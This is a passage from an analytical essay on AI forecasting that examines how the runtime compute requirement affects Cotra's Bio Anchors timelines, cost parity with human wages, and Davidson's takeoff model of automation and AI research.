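Even under the slowest trend, the margin in 2052 is more than a factor of ten. The superforecasters also expected training budgets to grow slowly, and using all their inputs moves the median date to about 2090, when an hour of runtime would cost a fraction of a cent. Pessimistic assumptions about chip prices push back the forecast dates for both cost parity and the training run.

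The starting price was also too high. In 2022 Cotra listed three corrections, which Hadshar reproduces. The A100, which Nvidia released shortly after her report, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the chip she had used. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed. And developers had learned to use about half of a chip's capacity during training instead of a third. If all three apply, computation was 6 to 13.5 times cheaper than she had thought, and an hour at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost between $27 and $60. The discount lowers the developer's costs, but customers may not receive it.

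Cotra's revised forecast was that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by 2025, which lowers the hourly cost to about $9.50. Epoch AI's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* estimates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, or about $8.60 an hour. That estimate is for the chip with the best price-performance. If it assumes the chip runs at full capacity, using only a third of that capacity would raise the cost to about $26 an hour. At any of these costs, parity with a $36-an-hour worker would come several years earlier than under the original trend.

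A wage of $36 an hour is appropriate for a rich country, but Cotra's definition concerns the growth of the world economy, and most of the world's workers earn far less. To match a wage of $3.60 an hour, the AI's running cost must fall by a further factor of ten. On her trend, that takes another eight years and delays cost parity to about 2037, still 15 years before her model's median date.

### Early arrival, cheap training and a larger F

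The cost condition is met in 2052 because prices will have had 32 years to fall, but Cotra's distribution includes much earlier dates. Her model gives transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030 and reaches 10% in 2031. At her original prices, running the AI for an hour in 2031 costs about $17. It would lose its price advantage over a $36-an-hour worker if F were a little more than twice her estimate, and the uncertainty about F is much larger than that.

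Forecasters who adapt Cotra's model to get shorter timelines move their median towards this range. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* arrives at 2036 for the availability of the training compute, which it distinguishes from widespread deployment. An hour then costs about $4.30, so F can be eight times larger before the cost reaches $36. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* keeps Cotra's other inputs but uses a training requirement they find more reasonable, and gets a median of about 2030, when F could be only 1.6 times larger. The lower prices in Cotra's 2022 corrections would multiply each of these margins by 6 to 13.5. An error in F would then be fairly unlikely to push the cost above $36 in 2036, but a tenfold to twentyfold underestimate would still do so in 2030.

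Running cost also depends on why the forecast date is early. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. Faster growth brings the training run forward, but it doesn't always lower running cost. Cheaper chips reduce both training and running costs. A bigger budget allows a bigger training run but doesn't change the hourly price of running the AI, so a forecaster who expects companies to spend ten times more than Cotra assumed will predict an earlier date and a more expensive AI worker. Better algorithms reduce running cost only to the extent that they reduce F. Effective compute combines all three, so its growth rate alone isn't enough to predict when the AI will be cheaper than a person.

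A small training requirement can produce an early forecast date. Cotra gives 5% weight to her lowest anchor, the brain's computation during childhood, at about 10²⁸ FLOP. On her 2020 assumptions, a developer could afford a run of that size in about 2027, for $2 billion. Her model would then date transformative AI to that year, even though an hour at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost about $52 and a worker at $36 an hour would be cheaper for at least that year. Cotra gave this anchor a low weight partly because it implied that a training run on the scale of AlphaStar's already had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI, and no such run had produced it.

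The last risk is that F is far above 10¹⁶, which can make a worker expensive even at the median date. A worker that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s costs about $50 an hour in 2052. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers unlikely but possible for the brain, it costs about $5,000 an hour. Whether the forecast accounts for this depends on why F is larger. If the model itself has to be bigger, it also takes more compute to train, so the forecast date is later and prices have longer to fall. If a model of the expected size has to reason at length or try a task many times, F rises but the training requirement doesn't. Cotra's calculation then gives the same date, but the worker may cost hundreds of times more to run.

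## How the runtime figure moves the biological anchors dates

A larger runtime requirement, F, pushes the dates in Bio Anchors later by increasing the computation needed for training. Each training example takes more computation to process, and a bigger model also needs more examples, so training computation grows faster than F does.

### The training equation

Cotra calculates training compute as

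Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must train on, where K sets the overall level and α determines how quickly the amount of data needed rises with the model's size. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in one data point, which is roughly how long a model has to run before the developer can tell whether it did better or worse than a slightly different version.

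A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so its horizon is about one second. For a model that handles customer service calls, Cotra suggests a few minutes at most. If the model has to get better at learning whole new skills, each attempt might take months. The horizon can be shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because the program's fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

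Cotra gives the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points of 3,600 seconds each, so training takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 2020 prices, the training run costs $200 million, while the finished model costs about a third of a cent per hour to run.

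For a transformative model, Cotra starts from her brain-based figure of 10¹⁶ for F and sets P about 30 times lower. A model with ten times the F therefore has ten times the parameters, and training compute is proportional to

F × F^α = F^(1+α)

With α at 0.8, a tenfold increase in F multiplies training compute by 10^1.8, or about 63. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude.

### From orders of magnitude to years

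The delay this causes depends on how fast affordable effective compute grows. On Cotra's assumptions, training budgets that double every two years add 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Compute prices that halve every two and a half years add 0.12, and algorithms that improve at the same rate add another 0.12. The total is 0.39 a year, so developers need 4.6 years to make up 1.8 orders of magnitude.

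An error in F moves late dates more than early ones because affordable compute grows more slowly later on. In the early 2040s the training budget reaches its limit of 1% of GDP, and then grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Affordable compute then grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and the same tenfold increase in F causes a delay of about seven years. Cotra's median date of 2052 falls in this slower period. Her limits on algorithmic progress can slow growth further, to about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, which doubles the delay to nearly 14 years.

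The delay also gives chips time to get cheaper. Over seven years, the price of computation falls by a factor of about seven, so an AI with ten times the F costs only about 1.4 times as much per hour to run when a developer can first afford to train it. If the delay is 4.6 years, the AI costs 2.8 times as much. Bio Anchors therefore corrects for much of an error in F, as long as F is higher because the model is bigger and not because it reasons for longer.

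### Horizon length

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds and has a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. The medium anchor extends to about a week and a half, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the long anchor to 32 years, with a median of 10³⁸ FLOP. She calculated these medians by combining a probability distribution for each term in the equation. Multiplying the central values instead gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP for the short anchor, so the equation is better for comparing cases than for reproducing her medians.

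The short and long anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 18 years of growth at the faster rate or 28 at the slower one. The runtime figure, F, would have to be nearly 8,000 times larger to raise the training requirement by as much.

The horizon does not directly affect running cost, because H does not appear in the hourly formula. Suppose two forecasters both put F at 10¹⁶, but one expects a medium horizon and the other a short one. At the faster rate of growth, the short-horizon forecaster's date is about nine years earlier. Chips are about 12 times more expensive at that date than at the later one, and so is an hour of the AI's work.

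Some ways of shortening the horizon also increase F. Cotra suggests that developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it combine many of them in a long chain of deductions or a large search. The model can then make a complex decision without training on feedback that takes months to arrive, but it has to perform all of those steps each time. She also suggests training the model to imitate the result directly, which would remove most of this extra compute. If a developer skips the imitation step, the shorter horizon still brings the date forward, but the model takes more compute to run.

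### What F does in each anchor

Cotra divides 90% of her weight among six anchors, and the effect of F differs between them. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training takes more compute than any anchor implies, in which case she assumes no transformative AI this century.

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Effect of a tenfold increase in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | × 10 if the brain computes more than Carlsmith thinks, otherwise none |
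| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | × 63 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | × 10 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | × 63 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | × 63 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | none directly, but × 10 if software is less efficient than Cotra thinks |

The genome anchor uses the same F as the neural network anchors but fixes the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. A larger F therefore increases the compute needed for each data point but not the number of data points. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a model, because it would perform millions of operations for each parameter at every step, far more than ordinary networks do.

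The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, then by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently. It doesn't specify the size of the model. Cotra thinks the anchor is most likely to be right if a model needs only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s and can learn from feedback within ten seconds. In 2027, the date this anchor implies, a model at 10¹² FLOP/s would cost about half a cent an hour to run, compared with $52 at 10¹⁶. The anchor could also be right if a brain-sized model learned from far less data than current models need, but that model would cost $52 an hour.

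The evolution anchor starts from the nervous systems of tiny worms, so the size of the human brain hardly affects it, but it still shares some inputs with F. Cotra applies the same adjustment to both for how well software compares with brains, and she derives the worm's FLOP/s from its roughly 7,500 synapses. If each synapse does ten times as much computation as she assumes, the FLOP/s estimates for the human brain and the worm both rise tenfold. A training run on the scale of the evolution anchor could also produce a much larger model. Cotra gives the example of a model that takes 10¹⁸ FLOP per subjective second to run, which is 100 times her central value of F.

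A tenfold increase in F, whatever the reason, raises the training requirement by a weighted average of about 1.5 orders of magnitude across the six anchors. At the slower rate of growth, this delays the date by about six years. The overall median would move by a similar amount, though the exact shift depends on which anchors have the most probability near the median.

### Cotra's 2022 update

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, more confidence in training with short horizons, and faster progress than she had expected.

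In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do. In 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most machine learning research, because this would speed up AI progress and soon produce systems that could do the rest. A model for this narrower job could be appreciably smaller, so the new definition reduces F as well as the training requirement. It also changes which wage matters for cost parity. AI researchers earn much more than most remote workers, and automating their work would take far fewer copies of the model than replacing a large part of the workforce.

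At her corrected chip prices, an hour at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs about $2.40 in 2030. If a researcher costs $200 an hour (an invented figure), F could be about 80 times larger before the AI cost as much as the researcher. Her early dates therefore depend less on F under the lower bar. But copies of the AI would have to share chips with the experiments they design, so the supply condition could still limit how much they speed up research.

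Her greater confidence in short horizons makes the AI more expensive to run when it arrives. She gave explicit weight to the idea that a roughly brain-sized language model might be enough if trained with a horizon of about one second, instead of the short anchor's 32. This lowers the training requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude and brings the date forward by almost four years at the faster rate of growth. F stays the same but computation is more expensive at the earlier date, so an hour of the AI's work costs about three times as much on arrival as it would with the 32-second horizon.

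### Smaller models trained on more data

The value of α has also changed since 2020. Cotra took 0.8 largely from a study by Kaplan and colleagues. In their 2022 work on the language model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to parameters to make the best use of a given amount of training compute. This makes α equal to 1, as noted in the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Training compute then grows as F squared, and a tenfold error in F moves the date by five to eight years.

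With a larger F, a shortage of data might delay training before a shortage of money does. A commenter notes that Cotra's median transformative model needs 22 trillion data points, while the blogger Nostalgebraist put the supply of public text at about 3.2 trillion word fragments. If F were ten times higher, the model would need about 140 trillion data points with α at 0.8, or 220 trillion with α at 1. Nostalgebraist's estimate leaves out audio, video and private messages, and developers can also train on feedback from tasks, so the shortage is less severe than it looks from these figures.

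Another commenter used the Chinchilla result to question whether a model needs to be as large as a brain. An animal can double the data it learns from only by living twice as long or taking in twice as much per second, and both have large drawbacks. Evolution may therefore have produced brains larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful. A developer with enough data could reach the same ability by training a much smaller model for longer.

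A critic agreed in reply that a small model can catch up with a large one for about the same total training compute. But he argued that the large model still learns more from each new example, and that this matters most for human-level AI. High-quality data is also harder to increase than computation. His objection is strongest for a worker who must learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, and weaker for one who repeats familiar tasks.

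The disagreement matters more for running cost than for the date. Suppose a developer trains a model a tenth of the size on ten times as much data, and it is just as capable. Training costs the same, so the date doesn't change, but an hour of the model's work costs a tenth as much. Cotra's equation doesn't allow this choice, because it calculates the amount of data from the model's size. A company that expects to run a model for billions of hours has a strong reason to spend more on training to make the model smaller.

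### The error in algorithmic progress

By 2026 Cotra's original median looked about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. She had assumed efficiency would rise by about 30% a year, while John Crox's review cites Epoch AI figures of about 200%. Her estimate relied mainly on the decline in compute needed to match an old image classifier. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks like this one, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard tasks at the frontier.

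In Crox's figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grows 3.6-fold and efficiency grows threefold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's assumptions for after 2025 imply even slower growth, about 2.5-fold a year, probably because she expected training budgets to rise fastest before then. With the Epoch AI figures, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030.

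At this rate, affordable compute grows about tenfold a year, so a tenfold error in F moves the date by less than two years. Faster progress makes the date less sensitive to F but makes the cost of the first AI workers more sensitive to it, because chip prices have less time to fall during a shorter delay. If F is ten times higher and chip prices still halve every two and a half years, the AI costs about six times as much per hour when it arrives, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 times on Cotra's original assumptions.

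Faster algorithmic progress lowers F only if it comes from smaller models. In that case, under Cotra's equation, F falls 1.8-fold for each threefold saving in training compute. A threefold saving every year for ten years would reduce F about 450 times, from 10¹⁶ to roughly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the progress doesn't come from smaller models, F stays at 10¹⁶. On Cotra's original price trend, an hour of work in 2030 costs five cents at the lower F and $22.50 at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

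An hour would also have cost five cents at her original median date of 2052 with F unchanged. Correcting the forecast thus moves the date 22 years earlier, while the hourly cost at arrival stays the same or rises by a factor of up to 450.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors* argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to the forecast because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. The paper also argues that horizons of seconds are too short and horizons of years too long, partly based on results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long a person would take to do the tasks a model can complete, which is different from Cotra's H. A model trained on feedback every few seconds may still manage a task that takes a person a day, so METR's results don't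 show how long a horizon its training required.

The retrospective also notes that METR's measurements began to rise faster around 2024, when developers introduced models that use more computation on each answer. It says this change is probably too small to explain much of the error in Cotra's date, and that she wasn't measuring it. Longer reasoning can matter far more for running cost, because it raises F without moving the date in Bio Anchors.

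## How Davidson's takeoff report defines AI that can do a task

Cotra forecasts the year in which a developer can afford to train a transformative model. Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it, so he has to define when AI can do a task. He says AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year. AI could "fully automate" the task if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it. Neither definition includes a price for an hour of the AI's work, because Davidson expects AI to be cheaper than people by the time it is good enough to do the task.

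### Tasks and their weights

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that happens in the human brain. A plumber's job therefore includes cognitive tasks, such as working out what has gone wrong and deciding what to do about it. Davidson means the smallest steps of a job, each of which AI either can or can't perform, rather than a larger activity like giving medical advice, where AI might manage some parts and fail at others.

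The *Takeoff speeds report* weights these tasks by what people earned from them in 2020:

Weight of a task = dollars people earn doing it / dollars people earn doing all tasks

Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 hours of radiology at $100 an hour and 5,000 hours of data entry at $10 an hour. The radiologists earn $100,000 and the clerks $50,000, so radiology has two thirds of the weight but a sixth of the hours. AI that could do only the data entry would count as performing 33% of the tasks.

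Weighting by earnings makes it less risky to ignore running cost. If the AI costs $40 an hour, it is more expensive than the clerks but cheaper than the radiologists, whose work carries two thirds of the weight. However, the weights are a poor guide to how many copies of the AI it takes to replace people. Replacing the clerks takes five times as many hours of AI work as replacing the radiologists, even though the clerks' work carries half as much weight.

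Davidson's main measure is the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He values 20% of cognitive tasks at about $10 trillion a year, since world GDP is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour.

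Davidson also admits that the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure, that the economy keeps adding new tasks, and that the share does not show what the AI costs.

### "Readily perform"

AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows so that the AI can do the task in practice, and if they could finish these changes within a year if they made them a priority.

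The definition excludes AI that can do a task only under artificial conditions. One of Davidson's examples is a model that can write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan, which someone still has to produce. If reorganising the office to supply such plans would take three years, or would cost more than it saves, the AI can't readily perform the task, even if it writes good presentations.

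The one-year limit also affects how quickly AI gets from 20% to 100%. Companies often automate part of a job by rearranging the rest of it over decades, and the definition doesn't count automation that depends on such slow changes. In Davidson's toy example, there are 100 small tasks, and each larger piece of work uses 90 of them. If it is impractical to automate part of a piece of work until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks, partial automation comes only shortly before full automation, and it comes for most kinds of work at about the same time. This is one reason he thinks the difference in training compute between 20% and 100% could be small.

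### "Fully automate"

Davidson's second definition adds the supply condition. If AI can perform half of all tasks but the world has only enough runtime compute for one copy, it can't fully automate those tasks. He also calls this definition "readily automate" and uses it in his main measure.

Davidson's report counts AI as able to do a task if it can produce more than people currently do. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. If each email takes a person five minutes (an invented figure), a billion emails take about 83 million hours of work, which would require about 3.5 million AI copies working around the clock at human speed. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running them all takes about 35 million chips that each perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If people who used to write emails have since moved into programming, replacing all the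 programmers takes more copies.

In a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson uses the same condition to distinguish AGI from what he calls 100%-AI, which also requires enough runtime compute to do all the cognitive work that people do.

Both definitions describe what AI could do, so even 100%-AI doesn't have to be in use anywhere. Davidson expects about three years between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. If developers align AI, so that it does what people intend, he expects organisations to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. He thinks that new technology usually spreads slowly, that workers and companies who stand to lose will resist, and that people will be cautious about handing over decisions.

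Davidson sometimes words the supply condition to include price. The published summary requires enough compute to "cheaply replace" the people who do a task, and a footnote in the full report refers to compute to "affordably automate" it. He doesn't put a number on either phrase. When he asks what the AIs would cost to run, he refers back to his argument that AI will be cheaper than people.

### The $10-an-hour argument

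The *Takeoff speeds report* says the measure of which tasks AI can perform "ignores the question: At what cost can AI perform the task?" Davidson justifies this with his estimate, mentioned earlier, of the cost of running a human brain. An A100 chip rents for $1 an hour and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a standard median estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

10¹⁵ / 10¹⁴ × $1 = $10 an hour

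Since computation keeps getting cheaper, he expects that AI able to perform a task will do it for less than a human would charge.

Davidson's assumed chip speed is reasonable for a busy data centre. An A100 can reach about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, and he assumes about a third of that. A chip that generates text for only a few users can be much slower, because it spends most of its time waiting for parameters from memory.

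The calculation also assumes the model fits on the chips. Cotra's central ratio is about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, so a model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has about 3 × 10¹³ parameters. At one byte each, they take up 30 terabytes, and an A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes. The operator therefore needs nearly 400 chips, which cost almost $400 an hour. These chips have enough FLOP/s to run nearly 40 copies that share one set of parameters. Each copy costs about $10 an hour if the operator can keep all of them busy, but an employer who wants one private copy has to pay for all the chips.

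The premise that AI will need as much computation as a brain is weaker. Davidson doubts how meaningful it is to state a brain's FLOP/s. More importantly, the employer pays for F, the FLOP/s of an AI that does the work, and Davidson's estimates of F for AGI are 10 to 100 times higher than his figure for the brain. The simulation's default is about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which fits the ratio of training to running compute discussed earlier. The table applies his calculation to each figure.

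| What runs on the chips | FLOP/s | Cost per hour at $1 per A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, in Davidson's footnote | 10¹⁵ | $10 |
| AI for 20% of tasks, central estimate in the full report | 10¹⁵ | $10 |
| AGI, published summary | 10¹⁶ | $100 |
| AGI, simulation default | about 1.67 × 10¹⁶ | about $167 |
| AGI, central estimate in the full report | 10¹⁷ | $1,000 |

The $10 figure therefore fits his estimate for the AI at the start of the takeoff period, but not his estimates for the AGI at the end. AI that costs $10 an hour is cheaper than most office workers in rich countries, while AI that costs $167 an hour is cheaper than only the very well-paid ones.

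Davidson assumes that an AGI doing research is about 60 times as productive as a human researcher. If all of that advantage lowered the cost of research, $1,000 of computing would buy the equivalent of 60 hours of a person's work, or about $17 per hour. But some of the advantage comes from speed and longer hours, which don't make the work cheaper. The 60-fold figure applies only to research and development.

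Falling prices give his conclusion more support. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* cites an Epoch AI estimate that FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, starting from the table's prices in 2023, an hourly cost of $167 would fall to a $36 wage by about 2029, and an hourly cost of $1,000 would do so by about 2035. Both dates come before 2043, the median year in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks in Davidson's simulation. Better algorithms might make these dates earlier, because all his estimates of F assume 2020 algorithms. He notes, though, that a new algorithm can reduce training compute without changing runtime compute.

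The argument is less secure for Davidson's early dates. The simulation gives a 10% chance of full automation by the second half of 2029. An hour of AI work would then cost about $31 at the default F and about $185 at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Whether AI is cheaper than a $36-an-hour worker therefore depends on which of his figures is right.

### Scarce chips and expensive first versions

One of two caveats Davidson gives to the argument in a footnote is that heavy demand could push chip prices back up. He says the effect depends on how quickly manufacturers can raise production, and concludes that in that case the supply of chips would be the main limit on the number of AIs.

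How far chip prices can rise before the argument fails depends on F. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an AI worker uses ten A100s, so it costs less than $36 an hour if each chip rents for less than $3.60 an hour. At the default, it uses 167 A100s, and each would have to rent for less than 22 cents an hour to stay below $36.

The second definition partly accounts for scarcity. If there are enough chips to replace every bookkeeper, their owners can't rent them all out for bookkeeping at more than bookkeepers earn, so either the rental price falls or some chips sit idle. This reasoning fails if the same chips could earn more elsewhere, for example by training the next model or replacing surgeons. Someone counting the world's chips could then conclude that AI can automate bookkeeping even though no chip owner would accept what a bookkeeping firm can pay.

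Davidson also cautions that the first AI able to perform a valuable task may be very expensive to run. In that case, he says, it is more meaningful to track when automating tasks becomes profitable than when AI can first perform them.

The two dates could be far apart. Davidson suggests that a developer might make up for a training run that is ten times too small by running the model for 100 times as long on each task. If the model otherwise needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, this raises the cost of an hour's work from $100 to $10,000 at his chip price. With chip prices halving every two and a half years, that cost would take 20 years to fall to $36. The smaller model would be somewhat cheaper to run, and better algorithms could shorten the wait, but a forecast of the first date would still be a poor guide to when employers will start using the AI.

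The effect of runtime cost on the length of takeoff depends on which AI is expensive. If 20%-AI and 100%-AI both take ten years to become cheap enough, both dates move back ten years and the time between them doesn't change. If only 100%-AI is too expensive at first, profitable automation takes longer to get from 20% to 100% than Davidson's main measure indicates.

### Profitable adoption and cost parity

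The word "profitable" in the definition of "readily" seems to cover running cost already. Whether adoption pays depends on two separate costs:

Profit from adoption = (wage − running cost per hour) × hours of work − cost of the changes

Suppose a firm pays ten bookkeepers $30 an hour for a total of 20,000 hours a year, and would have to spend $1 million to adapt its records and software to an AI. If the AI costs $10 an hour to run, the firm saves $400,000 a year and recovers the $1 million in two and a half years. If the AI costs $28 an hour, the firm saves only $40,000 a year and takes 25 years to recover it. Cost parity holds in both cases, but few firms would make the change at $28. At $100 an hour, the firm would lose $1.4 million a year even if the software were easier to install.

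Cost parity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for profitable adoption, at least if the AI's work is no better or faster than the bookkeepers'. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines "readily" as meaning that performing the task with AI would be profitable. On a literal reading, an AI that costs $167 an hour can't readily do the firm's bookkeeping, even if it never makes a mistake.

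Davidson expects the cost of running AI to be well below the wage, so he can still say that his measure ignores it. Whether adoption is profitable then depends on the cost of the changes it requires. If he is wrong about the running cost, the literal definition gives a later date than the one he uses.

The simulation has no check for this error. It assumes AI can readily perform a given share of tasks once a training run reaches a fixed threshold of effective compute. Users make any judgement about profitability when they choose that threshold, before the simulation starts. If chips became ten times more expensive, developers would reach the threshold later, but the threshold would stay the same, even though some of the tasks might no longer be profitable to automate.

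## Runtime compute inside automation models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the runtime requirement F to calculate how many AI workers are speeding up research and economic growth. An error in F can therefore change how fast AI improves in the simulation, even without a comparison between the cost of running AI and a human wage. The effect is usually small if AGI takes a huge amount of compute to train, but it can be large if AGI takes little.

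### One step of the simulation

Each step starts with the world's stock of chips, which Davidson measures by the FLOP they could perform in a year. The equations in the *Takeoff speeds report* amount to

Largest training run = world stock × share used for the run × algorithmic efficiency

Next year's stock = this year's stock + world output × share spent on chips × FLOP per dollar

In the simulation, AI takes over a task once the largest training run meets that task's training requirement and there is enough runtime compute to replace the people who do it. Those people then move to other tasks. Users set the training requirement for AGI and the effective compute gap, which is how many times more training compute it takes to do 100% of tasks than 20%. A formula sets the requirements for the other tasks, so that each further order of magnitude of training compute unlocks more tasks than the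 one before.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs are capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The output determines how much capital, compute and automation the next step starts with. A better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips.

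Higher spending causes most of the acceleration at first. Davidson expects a "wake-up", when governments and large companies realise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy. After that, he expects world spending on computation to grow by about 22% a year, spending on hardware research by 17% and spending on software research by 25%. The largest training run also takes a growing share of the world's computing capacity, up to about 10%, which is equivalent to using 30% of all chips for four months.

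### What a larger F does to research

In the simplest version of Davidson's equations, the input to software research is

Research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI does, and C is the effective compute that runs AI for research. Davidson leaves out the constant that converts compute into workers. With F put back in, the equation becomes

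Research input = L^(1−f) × (C / F)^f

If F is ten times higher, research input falls by a factor of 10^f, where f is the fraction of tasks that AI does. This factor is 1.8 when AI does a quarter of the tasks, 3.2 at half, and ten at full automation. An error in F therefore has its largest effect late in the takeoff.

F has less effect on growth rates. For a fixed f, research input grows at the rate

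(1 − f) × growth of L + f × growth of C

and F drops out. Davidson uses this formula to work out when AI starts to matter more than rising human investment. If C grows by 100% a year and human input by 25%, AI's contribution overtakes that of extra people when f passes 25%, whatever the value of F. For chip production, where machines and buildings do more of the work, he puts the crossover at about 45%.

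This version leaves out bottlenecks. In the full simulation, tasks that AI performs in abundance become less important, and the remaining tasks limit output. Davidson calculates that with physical capital and technology fixed, even infinite cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold. Once AIs are plentiful, having ten times as many adds little, so an error in F distorts the economic growth forecast less.

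Software research can feed back on itself because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Davidson shows that if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even without new chips. He estimates that each doubling of research yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, half of what the data for image classifiers suggest. This condition doesn't depend on F, which affects only how long the first doubling takes. The feedback loop also requires that new algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI, as well as to train it.

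### Easy and hard tasks

Davidson gives different tasks different runtime requirements. His central estimates are 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for AI that can do 20% of tasks and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AGI, a gap of two orders of magnitude. The corresponding gap for training is four orders of magnitude. It is larger because training compute grows roughly with the square of F, and because longer horizons raise only the training requirement.

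Davidson counts AGIs by dividing the world's FLOP/s by the FLOP/s required for the most demanding task. This is conservative, because smaller models could do the easier work. Suppose a fifth of the work requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the requirements of the rest are spread evenly, in orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The average requirement is then about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the same chips replace almost six times as many people as there are AGIs in Davidson's count.

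Davidson also adjusts for productivity. He gives AIs a factor of three for working around the clock and two for better motivation, which makes an AGI six times as productive as a person in goods and services. For research, he multiplies this by ten for speed, because one fast AI working in sequence wastes less effort than many people working in parallel. This gives the 60-fold advantage mentioned earlier.

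The simulation's default for F is 1.67 × 10¹⁶, which is about one-sixth of his central estimate for AGI, 10¹⁷. The factor of six appears to explain the difference. If so, the default is the compute needed to replace one worker, and anyone who multiplies the resulting number of AIs by six counts the advantage twice.

The default is then suitable for the supply condition but too low for calculating the hourly price, because only the factor of two for motivation reduces the cost of an hour's work. At Davidson's price of $1 an hour for an A100, an hour of human-equivalent work would cost about $500, compared with $167 at the default.

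### AI researchers after the training run

The *Takeoff speeds report* has a worked example of how many AIs a developer could put to work after training AGI. The general formula is

AI workers = training FLOP × share of the cluster used / (length of the run in seconds × F)

In the example, training takes 10³² effective FLOP over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The developer then uses 10% of the cluster to run AIs that do software research. If each AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the developer can run 100 million of them.

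Davidson compares this with the work needed to double algorithmic efficiency. He guesses that about 20,000 good researchers were working on AI software at the time and doubled efficiency every two years, so a doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He expects a doubling to take 100 times as much work by the time of AGI, or 4 million researcher-years. A hundred million AIs could do that in about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month.

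The same calculation for other training requirements gives very different numbers of AI researchers.

| Training requirement, effective FLOP | AI researchers if F = 10¹⁶ | If F = 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10³⁰ | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10³² | 100 million | 10 million |
| 10³⁴ | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 10³⁶ | 1 trillion | 100 billion |

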